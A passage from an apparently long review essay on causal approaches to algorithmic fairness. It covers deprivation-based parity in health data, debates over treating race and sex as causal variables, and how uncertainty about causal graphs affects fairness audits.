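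The theorem also has little direct use in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled out strict racial quotas in 1978 and effectively ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Another of the paper's results is closer to current policy. In a version of the model with more specific assumptions about scores, admitting the top few per cent from every region moves places from the rich region to the poor one, regardless of applicants' race. Texas has a plan of this kind based on high schools.

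### Five years' difference in a first mammogram

The health example uses about 54,000 breast screening records from 2012 to 2022, covering around 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system. Among white women, those in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than those in the least deprived areas, and the medians differed by nearly five years. The system gives the same screening advice everywhere, so different guidelines can't explain the gap, but transport and access to clinics might. The recorded gap could also be larger or smaller than the real one if some women had earlier screenings elsewhere.

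Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in poor areas had their first screening at the ages usual in rich ones. They created 100,000 artificial people for each region, assigned cancers using national rates by age, and allocated 10,000 screenings. A screening counted as an early detection if it came no later than the year the cancer began, on the assumption that regular screening would follow. With all the screenings in the poor region, early detections rose by 7%, from about 1,367 to 1,461.

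That gain follows almost automatically from the set-up, because when the first screening happens earlier, more cancers are still to come. The simulation roughly estimates the benefit of closing the age gap, but it can't show which change to transport or clinics would close it, or how many lives that would save. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation leaves out genetic and other influences on cancer, and they make no causal claims about structural barriers.

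### Is a place just another attribute?

The "Social Determinant Parity" that Tang and colleagues propose is mathematically demographic parity with area deprivation in place of race, and *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* had already treated neighbourhood status as a sensitive attribute. Tang and colleagues argue that a social determinant isn't a trait of a person, and that their aim is to find the conditions that create unequal groups in the first place. Their argument is stronger for remedies, because a city that finds a gap between districts can fund the worse-off ones but can't change people's race.

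The other objection they consider is that causal models already cover social determinants, since an arrow from race to education stands for segregated schools and everything else in between. They answer that changing a person's race in such a model is not the same as changing a school's budget. A bad school also harms pupils of every race, and an analysis that starts from race will miss that shared harm. This answer seems right, and it is the best argument in the paper.

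They overreach when they add that race isn't a plausible cause of conditions in the environment. In their own example, lenders and officials used race to decide who could live where, so a person's race has influenced which district's air they breathe, even though it doesn't change the air itself. In an appendix, they accept that their proposal doesn't conflict in principle with causal fairness and could work alongside it.

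Combining the two is technically awkward because most causal models assume that changing one person's circumstances doesn't change anyone else's. But if one resident's income rises, so does the neighbourhood's average, which may affect the neighbours and in turn the resident. A company could also misuse a deprivation score as a legal substitute for race. Tang and colleagues recommend checking how closely each measure tracks race, recalculating it with different boundaries, and using it to audit systems. They recommend using it for decisions about individuals only as a documented exception.

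### Race and place in Australian hospitals

The ICU study shows what analysis by race and measuring access to doctors would each miss. Its Australian model includes the wealth of a patient's postcode, but only as a confounder, so the 1.8-point figure combines the effect of living in a poor area with the effect of being young and can't be used to estimate what a new clinic would achieve. The Radar does compare places, but only by the gap between Indigenous residents and their neighbours. If an area has so few doctors that both groups enter intensive care at three times the national rate, the ratio between them is 1 and the map shows no risk there. Measuring access to doctors would reveal that problem, but not an Indigenous patient's bad treatment at a well-staffed clinic, which an analysis by race might.

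Moynihan, Russ and colleagues (2025), in *Social determinants of health and intensive care unit admission rates and outcomes*, compared 77,233 ICU admissions of Australian children by Indigenous status and area disadvantage. Children from the most disadvantaged fifth of areas entered intensive care at a rate of 1.93 per 1,000 a year, compared with 1.26 in the least disadvantaged fifth. The rate was 1.91 for Indigenous children and 1.60 for non-Indigenous children. After adjustment for clinical differences, children from the most disadvantaged areas had an estimated 18% higher odds of dying in the ICU than other children (confidence interval 3% to 36% higher). The estimate for Indigenous children was 15% higher, but the interval ran from 8% lower to 43% higher.

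The estimates for place and Indigenous status are almost the same size, and the one for Indigenous status is less certain partly because the data include far fewer Indigenous children. The results therefore don't show that only place matters. Moynihan and colleagues analysed the two factors in separate models because they expected them to overlap too much for a single one. The disadvantage index also takes into account the share of Indigenous people in an area, so these figures can't show how much of an Indigenous child's risk comes from where the child lives.

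## Can race and sex be variables in a causal model?

Moynihan and colleagues couldn't tell how much of an Indigenous child's risk came from being Indigenous and how much from living in a poor area. Some critics of causal models think even better data couldn't fully separate the two, because where people live and how others treat them are part of what it is to belong to a racial group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the best-known argument of this kind, mainly about sex. If they are right, an analyst who draws an arrow from sex to its supposed effects has already abstracted sex from its social context, which is the mistake that supporters of causal graphs hoped to correct.

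### What an arrow assumes

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann return to the Berkeley case, in which the gap between men's and women's admission rates vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind causal graphs, draws arrows from sex to department and from both of these to admission. In equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

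Pearl treats the direct effect of sex, which doesn't run through the choice of department, as intentional discrimination. An analyst can calculate it by imagining that everyone applies to mathematics and comparing the admission rate if all applicants report being male with the rate if they all report being female. The analyst can instead let people choose departments as they do now and change only the sex on the form.

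Both calculations assume modularity, which means that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Suppose women make up a tenth of the applicants to a mathematics department. The department admits 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, because professors think of mathematics as a subject for men. The direct effect is 10 percentage points. Under modularity, it would still be 10 points if half of the applicants were women. But if professors saw so many women applying, they might stop thinking of mathematics as a subject for men, and the second equation would change along with the first.

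A modeller could reply that this is ordinary feedback and add a variable for the professors' expectations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the stronger claim that if the analyst changes enough of what usually goes with being a woman, the variable "sex" no longer stands for the same thing.

### Causes and constituents

A cause exists separately from its effect and comes before it, as when somebody throws a rock and a window breaks. A constitutive relation, by contrast, holds between a thing and whatever makes it the thing it is. For example, two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, not the cause of one.

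Religion shows why the difference matters. An analyst might draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection of Christ and belief in the pope's infallibility, then intervene so that all Catholics attend a Saturday synagogue service instead of Mass. Under modularity, "Catholic" keeps its meaning and all its other effects. The analyst could remove belief in the resurrection in the same way and still claim to be measuring the effect of being Catholic. The problem is that these interventions change the category itself. A single Catholic can skip Mass and reject the pope's authority without changing it, because the Church continues as before.

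Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works similarly. More men than women apply to study mathematics, people encourage boys more than girls to see it as a suitable career, and decision-makers associate it with men. In Pearl's graph, such patterns are effects of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think many of them are part of sex as a social status, as distinct from physical features such as chromosomes. If so, an analyst who sets them to new values is no longer measuring the effect of the same thing.

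Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main argument for this uses the example of earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but few people would see this as the kind of discrimination that worries them when it is based on sex. Rejecting these applicants would be a much more serious wrong in a society that steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, and treated them as a distinct type in many other ways, although the trait would be the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the groups we worry about must be more than sets of people who share a trait. They add that the direct effect of sex is discriminatory because of the "indirect" effects that an analyst sets aside to isolate it.

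The earlobe example explains well why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong, but it doesn't establish that the social patterns are part of sex. Someone could hold that sex is a physical trait, that society attaches consequences to it, and that these consequences make discrimination worse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave to other philosophers a full defence of social construction, the view that social practices make these categories what they are.

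Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers draw constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. Pearl's graph helps an analyst ask how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to mathematics. They doubt that the answer reveals whether admissions are fair in the actual world, where far fewer women apply. A constitutive diagram would help an analyst ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if mathematics were no longer a masculine subject. People would then need a moral theory to decide which treatment is wrong, given what the category is. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that "discrimination" both describes an action and evaluates it, as "cruelty" does, so nobody can detect it with a counterfactual alone.

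This proposal is much less developed than the method it would replace. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw no constitutive diagram for sex, and they give no procedure for using one to reach a finding about Berkeley. Finding out whether a particular department turned women away would still require its admission figures.

### If Nora had not been Latina

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to counterfactual statements in general, which developers use to define fairness and to explain decisions to the people affected. Suppose a bank uses software to deny a loan to a woman named Nora, and someone suggests that she would have received it if she had not been Latina.

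To assess that statement, one has to decide what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social status produced by history and power, they doubt that anyone can change it for one person while keeping everything else the same. The statement is easy to make sense of only if race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

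Their second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on what race is. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the imagined worlds most similar to ours. But similarity is vague. Most people would accept that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the button failed would be far more like ours than one in which the war happened. In Nora's case, someone has to decide whether the imagined applicant has the same address, schooling and income. Pearl answers that people share a mental picture of how the world works, and use it to decide what to keep fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions have different pictures.

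They turn these worries into ten questions for developers to answer before using a counterfactual, such as whose account of race they rely on and what they lose by turning race into a variable. The argument about social status is too quick, because later writers have found ways to vary a person's status in a model without treating it as biological. The point about similarity is harder to answer, because a causal graph does settle what stays fixed, but the analyst has to choose the graph.

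### What the employer perceives

Any objection to causal tests has to account for experiments that seem to detect discrimination well. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew more callbacks. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more. The researchers chose the names using birth certificates and then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't recognise them as disproportionately African-American.

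James Greiner and Donald Rubin say that experiments like this one change an employer's perception of race, so nobody has to imagine changing race itself. Kusner and colleagues defended counterfactual fairness in a similar way. But Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that perception can't replace race throughout a causal graph. Race may affect hiring directly, through the employer's reaction to it, and indirectly, through the applicant's education. An employer reading a résumé can't have affected the applicant's earlier schooling by perceiving their race.

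Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what the employer perceives. They imagine a society that believes in witches and recognises them by their pointed hats and warts. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. If she has a flat hat and no warts, they see a lady talking to herself. If she has a pointed hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. The hat and warts change which action the observers see, even though her movements are the same.

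Psychologists have found something similar with race. In one study, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Other studies have found that names associated with Black people affect what readers assume about a person's income and criminal record. So a researcher who gives two applicants the same credentials may not have made them equal in the reader's mind.

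Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this to question a 2022 study by Gaebler, Goel and others, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges, past arrests and other details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had limited effects on charging. But the same arrest record can mean different things depending on how heavily a neighbourhood is policed. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example of two neighbourhoods with equal crime but unequal policing, 20% of people without an arrest record in the heavily policed neighbourhood are offenders, compared with 39% in the other. An analyst who matches people by their number of arrests has in effect decided that prosecutors should ignore this difference and treat clean records from both neighbourhoods alike.

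The 2024 paper is more moderate than the 2020 paper. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, as long as they state a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment would be fair. They seem right to require a theory of fair treatment, and this requirement doesn't depend on their view of race. The arithmetic about arrest records is the same whether race is a biological trait or a social status.

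### Signals and sticks

Weinberger's model includes both race and the signals people use to detect it. On this account, an experimenter manipulates a signal, such as a name, by setting it to what it would have been if the applicant's race had been different. A dealer could similarly test whether buyers pay for authenticity by listing a genuine painting as a forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into a genuine painting, and the high value people place on authenticity is a social fact, but a painting's authenticity is still distinct from its label. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be socially constructed without consisting of the signals people use to recognise it.

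This reasoning also applies to studies in which nobody assigns the signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day with stops at night, assuming that officers couldn't see a driver's race before stopping a car in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would be evidence that officers were taking race into account.

The method works less well when there are many signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Voters may still have treated Clinton unfairly, because people may judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman. A better experiment would change the smiling too, but it is unclear where the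 changes should stop. Weinberger accepts that if the list of signals is open-ended, claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning.

Software is an easier case than a theatre audience because it receives a fixed list of inputs. An auditor can change an applicant's recorded sex and rerun the program, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. The auditor still has to decide whether to change the applicant's job history as well.

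Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead call race a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements that researchers can vary separately, and they count a name as one of the sticks. This fits the idea of social construction better than treating a name as a mere signal. But Weinberger objects that it doesn't explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names so carefully, which mattered because employers inferred race from them. Sen and Wasow also leave open how the elements relate to the whole bundle, so it isn't clear when an effect of a name counts as an effect of race.

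### Keeping race and sex fixed

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing anyone's race or sex. They use "backtracking" counterfactuals to ask what else would have had to be different for a rejected woman to get the job as a woman, whereas an analyst using an ordinary counterfactual might ask whether she would have got it if she had been a man. The backtracking method changes a person's starting conditions but none of the model's equations, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that some equations would still hold if others changed.

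In one of their examples, an employer hires everyone in the majority group, but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications are above a threshold. Minority applicants below the threshold would need better qualifications to get the job, and majority applicants wouldn't. Bynum and colleagues measure both the effort a different result would take and the opportunities that people have to get each result. Write S for whatever counts as opportunity, here qualifications, and use asterisks for the imagined alternatives. Equality of opportunity between groups a and b then requires

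P(S* | D* = d, A = a) = P(S* | D* = d, A = b)

for each possible decision d. In other words, the imagined people who get the job must have the same spread of qualifications in both groups. The employer in the example fails, because successful minority applicants all have qualifications above the threshold while successful majority applicants have any qualifications at all.

Bynum and colleagues tested a version for individuals on simulated hiring data. When unequal circumstances had affected one of the qualifications, none of their models satisfied the criterion. They note that even a random predictor would fail, since it can't undo the earlier inequality. They found the same with data on law students when they counted entrance test scores as part of opportunity. Because even random decisions can fail it, the criterion is a poor test of whether the decision-maker discriminates, but it may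 reveal the kind of earlier injustice that concerns Green.

Backtracking therefore avoids the modularity problem partly by answering a different question. US law prohibits certain treatment "because of" sex, and knowing what else would have changed the result doesn't settle whether sex did. The law school model still has separate variables for race and test scores, with an arrow between them. Someone who accepts Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2020 argument could object to that graph even though nobody intervenes on race.

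### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues give the most complete reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). They want to keep both the claim that race can cause worse treatment and the claim that names, education and social position partly make up race. These claims seem to conflict only if all the variables have to go in one causal model, a requirement Mossé and colleagues reject.

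Mossé and colleagues start with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, "because it was crimson" and "because it was red" are both true explanations. A single graph with both variables would violate modularity, since nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade. So they use two graphs, one in which the shade causes pecking and a simpler one in which the colour does. They connect the graphs with an alignment, a rule that translates values in the detailed model into values in the simpler one. Here it translates crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue.

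The simpler model is a proper abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent. This means that an analyst gets the same answer by intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result as by translating first and then intervening in the simpler model. If τ is the alignment and "do" marks an intervention, the condition for the bird is

P(pecks | do(shade = s)) = P(pecks | do(colour = τ(s)))

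for every shade s. Suppose the bird pecks at 90% of crimson objects and 90% of scarlet ones. Then making an object red has a definite effect. If it pecked at 90% of scarlet objects but only 30% of crimson ones, the effect would depend on the shade, and "red" would be too coarse a variable.

For race, the detailed model contains features such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social relations, and a theory of race supplies the alignment. On a "thin" theory, only appearance and ancestry determine someone's race, while on a "thick" theory, social facts do too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's problem arises from thick theories. To change a person's race in the model, an analyst changes enough of the detailed features that the person would count as a different race under the theory.

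The résumé experiment needs a second alignment, which drops every feature that isn't on the résumé. Take two résumés that differ only in the name, Greg on the first and Jamal on the second. Many different people could have sent each one. Let race 1 be the most common race among those who could have sent the first, and race 2 the most common among those who could have sent the second. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

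P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

The experimenters measured the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is the effect of race. They don't have to change the name without changing race. A change in the detailed model should produce a change in the simpler one, just as turning an object from crimson to cyan also turns it from red to blue. Mossé and colleagues conclude that this removes the modularity problem.

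It does so only if the alignments are close to consistent, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are. A stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more, so the effect of changing the name depended on the rest of the résumé. An analyst could add a separate variable for credentials to the simpler model, but on a thick theory education is part of race, so the original problem might return. Mossé and colleagues accept approximate consistency, and they treat it as a largely empirical question whether race is a useful way to group the detailed features.

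Mossé and colleagues also answer Kohler-Hausmann's worry that changing one element in the bundle of sticks could change the whole. For example, if researchers flooded a city with résumés from people named Jamal, employers might come to associate the name with race differently. They reply that an alignment can depend on how common a name is. Researchers running a small experiment can ignore this, but policymakers whose policy affects everyone may not be able to.

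Their solution is also less useful for the causal methods that fairness researchers use most. Plečko and Bareinboim's method of dividing a gap requires race to be in the same graph as jobs and education. Mossé and colleagues think a single graph containing race and its signals makes sense only if the signals aren't part of race. So on a thick theory, they can explain how race caused a bank to reject someone, but they haven't justified dividing the bank's gap into a direct part and a part that comes through jobs.

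### The choices that remain

Mossé and colleagues don't claim to have shown that audits detect discrimination, and they agree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that any such finding relies on moral assumptions. Researchers can change an applicant's likely race by replacing the name Greg with Jamal, or by replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. These changes may affect callbacks differently, and if so, researchers have to decide how much each difference matters.

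Experimenters also have to choose whom to compare. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers in job interviews, and both wear skirts and makeup. In a single causal graph, experimenters who keep clothing the same have to treat it as separate from gender, which seems wrong. In a model with two levels, they can treat clothing as part of gender and still keep it the same to study how employers treat men who don't conform to gender norms. Whether that is the right comparison depends on what kind of unfairness they care about.

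The US Supreme Court faced such a choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and ruled that this was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. More data about the employer couldn't have settled which comparison was right.

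Finally, Mossé and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim that race caused worse treatment. Their example is a child, Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This can mean that she could watch it if she were an adult, or that she could watch it if society had different norms for children. Similarly, saying that someone suffered racial discrimination can mean that she would have fared better if her race had been different, or if race itself had been constituted differently. The second meaning is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted constitutive diagrams to reveal, but Mossé and colleagues count both as causal claims and don't choose between them. An auditor who changes an applicant's details and reruns a hiring program can test only whether the applicant would have fared better with a different race. To find out how applicants would fare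 in a society where race was constituted differently, the auditor would need a theory of how that society would work.

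## What if the causal graph is uncertain?

Even if race can be a variable in a causal model, as Mossé and colleagues argue, an analyst still needs the right model and seldom knows which it is. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of uncertainty about the model. The bank with the 30-point gap in approvals illustrates three of them.

The graph may leave out an unmeasured confounder. If age accounts for some of the ten points that look like a direct effect, an analyst whose records omit age will attribute all ten to the bank's treatment of the group.

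The direction of an arrow can also be uncertain. People with steady jobs tend to live in places with good transport. Good transport may help people get steady jobs, or people may move to places with better transport once they have steady jobs. A city deciding whether new buses would narrow the gap in employment needs to know which way the effect runs.

People can also disagree about whether a path is legitimate, as with the 20 points that come through jobs.

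Better data can reduce the first two doubts. The bank could record ages, and it could follow people for several years to see whether the job or the move came first. Some doubt will remain, because nobody can use observational data to rule out every hidden confounder, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) point out in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*.

Evidence about why group 0 has fewer steady jobs would help resolve the dispute over whether the path is legitimate, but people who agree on the history can still disagree about legitimacy. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that anti-discrimination law lets an employer hire by educational achievement even after discriminatory schools have held some applicants back, if the achievements matter for the job and race plays no part. Green could accept those facts and still call the result unfair.

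### Learning a graph from data

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 different causal graphs, so analysts often use causal discovery, which means having an algorithm search for graphs that fit the data. Many of these algorithms test which variables stop being related once others are known. Suppose A tells you nothing more about C once you know B. Three graphs fit that pattern:

A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C

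More records of the same kind can't distinguish A → B → C from A ← B → C, but an experiment might, and so might knowing which variable came first. The graph A → B ← C leaves a different pattern in the data, because A and C are unrelated until you know B. A discovery algorithm therefore often returns a graph in which only some arrows have a direction. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports this problem with three algorithms on the Adult census dataset.

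The errors can be large. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a graph for 299 heart failure patients, then ran four algorithms on the patients' records. The expert's graph had 27 links, and the best algorithm recovered 10 of them. Switching from the expert's graph to one of the discovered graphs changed the estimated direct effect of gender on death from −6.88% to +3.17%. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign means little. It matters more that all but one of the variables went from mediator to confounder, which means they no longer carried an effect of gender. The expert's graph can't be treated as the truth either, because it relies on one person and the published literature, and it contains loops, which standard causal graphs don't allow.

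Language models can also propose causal graphs. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, the same team (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small OpenAI model from 2024 the names and descriptions of the variables in an Alzheimer's dataset, and compared three ways of prompting it for a graph. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The method that came closest to the reference overall usually left out any arrow from sex. All five of its runs led to the wrong answer on whether sex affects the score, as did seven of the ten runs with the other two methods. A newer model might do better, but a graph can be good overall and still be wrong about the one path an audit needs.

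### Restrictions in place of a full graph

Analysts who can't draw a whole graph usually know something about it, for example that a criminal record doesn't change a person's age. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, built an audit around such knowledge:

1. The analyst lists restrictions, such as which variables come before others and which arrows can't exist.
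2. A program repeatedly resamples the training data, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and runs a discovery algorithm on each sample.
3. It keeps every graph that fits each sample, trying both directions for an unresolved arrow where the rest of the graph allows.
4. With each graph, it estimates what people's records would have been if they had belonged to the other group, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

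The audit then reports a range of answers instead of one. It also measures how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of them, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if the arrow is in all or none of the graphs, and 1 if it is in half of them. Valério and colleagues average it over all the arrows that appear at least once.

They first simulated 1,000 people with a sensitive attribute set by coin flip and two other features. With no restrictions, the average entropy was 0.77. They then took the people in group 0 who got a negative prediction from a logistic regression. The share who would have got a positive one in group 1 ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the graph. Requiring the attribute to come before both features cut the entropy to 0.37 and narrowed the range to 50–67%. The attribute and the features mostly formed a chain like the one above,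 and in two of the three graphs that fit a chain, a feature influences the attribute. Changing the attribute in those two graphs changes nothing else, so the classifier looks fair. The requirement rules out both graphs, which probably explains the lower entropy and narrower range.

A false restriction on the causal graph can give auditors false confidence in their results. When Valério and colleagues dropped the ordering and ruled out any influence of the attribute on the first feature, the average share fell to 0.4%, with a range of 0% to 7%. The data and the classifier were the same, but the audit now strongly indicated no discrimination.

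Valério and colleagues then audited classifiers trained on the COMPAS data, taking its flawed arrest records as given. They required race, age and sex to come before criminal history and the current charge, and did not allow any of the three to influence another. With these restrictions, average entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.26, so the graph as a whole became less uncertain. But entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the part made up of race and whatever it influences, which is the part that matters for racial bias. On the Adult dataset, similar restrictions raised both figures, though that analysis used only ten resamples. They explain that the restrictions removed arrows that had low uncertainty but made no sense, and that there was more uncertainty about which of the plausible arrows to choose.

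Greater uncertainty about the graph didn't make the verdict less certain. With the restrictions in place, the COMPAS audit found that 27% to 42% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black, depending on the classifier, even though none of the classifiers used race as an input. On Adult, the audit went from finding no clear discrimination to confidently finding unfairness to women. Disagreement about the graph's arrows matters only if it changes the answer, so the range of answers is more useful to an auditor than the entropy.

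For one COMPAS classifier, both ends of that range were 28.8%. The figure is less certain than this suggests, because the range covers only the graphs that one algorithm found under one set of restrictions, and the method assumes there are no hidden variables.

### Three algorithms on the same census data

Zanna and colleagues compared algorithms instead of resamples. They ran three of them on Adult, with the outcome being whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and counted only paths in which every arrow had a direction:

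- **PC**, which tests for independence, found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, including through marital status and working hours.
- **GES**, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, kept the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race.
- **FCI**, which allows for hidden common causes, found a complete path only from marital status. It left race, sex and age unresolved.

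An auditor who ran only GES might report that race doesn't affect income. Zanna and colleagues would allow only the narrower claim that GES found no path from race to income among these variables. The census data don't directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schooling, so a missing path is poor evidence that race makes no difference.

They don't claim that the three graphs are equally believable. They also mention no restrictions like those Valério and colleagues used to reach a confident verdict on the same dataset. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if the algorithms were restricted to graphs consistent with undisputed facts, such as that marital status doesn't determine age.

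Zanna and colleagues worry most about what happens after the analysis, when a manager or regulator reads a summary that leaves out the doubts. "Causal humility" is their name for keeping the weight an institution gives to a causal claim in proportion to the evidence. Analysts should disclose the assumptions that could change the result, leave room for others to challenge it, and accept "unresolved" as a finding. To carry this information along with an audit, they propose a document called a Causal Card, with six entries:

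| Entry | What the card for Adult records |
|---|---|
| Claim and setting | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has an identifiable path to income |
| Causal graphs considered | The outputs of PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; discrimination and inherited wealth are not in the data |
| Stability | The paths found depend on the algorithm |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
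| Response | No firm claim about a discriminatory path on the basis of one algorithm |

Uncertainty applies to particular claims, since the same graph can be reliable about sex and useless about race. An unresolved claim doesn't excuse doing nothing, and Zanna and colleagues think a risk of serious discrimination may justify precautions. They also warn that institutions may understate uncertainty to get a system approved or exaggerate it to avoid fixing one.

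A card could help with that, but nobody has tested whether it does. Zanna and colleagues did not try the cards on auditors or managers, and they offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to include. A company that wants a "stable" result could leave out the graphs that contradict it. The card would at least show an outsider which graphs the company considered.

### Needing to know less

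Another response is to use methods that require knowing less of the graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups variables into clusters and asks only how the clusters influence one another. In an example about hiring for physically demanding work, seven variables form four clusters: gender and nationality, physical test scores, medical results, and education. The algorithm then considers 6 pairs of clusters instead of 21 pairs of variables, and needs far fewer statistical tests, each of which could give a wrong result.

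The data may still fit several cluster graphs. Chikahara's method lists the sets of clusters that an analyst might have to adjust for and trains the model to reduce the worst unfairness found under any of them. At least one of these sets is right if the assumptions hold, including the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. The employer also has to decide whether physical test scores are an acceptable basis for hiring, so the method doesn't settle the dispute over legitimacy.

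Researchers use sensitivity analysis to deal with hidden confounders. They assume confounding of a certain strength and calculate how far it could change the result. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance test scores. To be counterfactually fair, the model uses only the parts of those earlier grades and scores that race doesn't explain. But if something unrecorded, such as private tutoring, raised both, the estimates of those parts would be wrong.

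Kilbertus and colleagues vary the strength of this hidden link and calculate how much the predictions would change if a student's race were different. Experts then judge how strong the link could plausibly be. On the law school data and on a survey of British health service staff, the supposedly fair predictor was, even in the worst case, less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one of which left out race. The comparison is loose because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the supposedly fair one, not by changing anyone's race.

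### Does the uncertainty defeat causal claims?

A sceptic could conclude that causal fairness claims are not worth making, because small errors in a graph can change the verdict, discovery algorithms disagree, and asking experts may not help. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that these algorithms need to be complemented by expert knowledge, but that experts are not guaranteed to agree. In an example from *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), an aid agency consults two experts who disagree about whether political conflict can cause famine directly or only indirectly. Experts on lending or policing could easily disagree in the same way about how race affects a decision.

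The opposite view is that every fairness claim depends on assumptions like these, and a causal graph only makes them visible. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this view. Its main experiments test ordinary metrics against three problems other than hidden confounding, the topic for which it is sometimes cited: labels that misrepresent the real outcome, people missing from the data, and the institution's own policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. All 14 of the standard datasets it examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

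Small amounts of error can make a fairness metric uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues studied a model trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing from the data, the true violation of equalized odds could, in the worst case, be as large as the metric allows. Suppose, for example, that a dataset of 1,000 people includes 100 from a minority, 20 of whom are recorded as having a high income. If 5% of all labels are wrong, that is 50 errors, enough to affect all 20, so the model's true positive rate for the minority could be almost anything. Real errors are unlikely to be concentrated this way, but the metric alone isn't enough to rule that out.

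Predictive parity was the least robust metric across the datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust because it ignores the outcome, but Hardt and colleagues objected to it partly for that reason.

Medical researchers have faced the same choice for longer. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* advises researchers who can't tell which graph is right to draw every plausible one and report all the results that differ. On this view, refusing to use a graph leaves the choice among them to chance. Few researchers follow the spirit of that advice, even though causal graphs let them state their assumptions openly. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 published graphs and found that about 70% came with no stated justification for their arrows. Studies reported expert help for only 15%. More than half of the studies adjusted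 for a different set of variables than their own graph called for.

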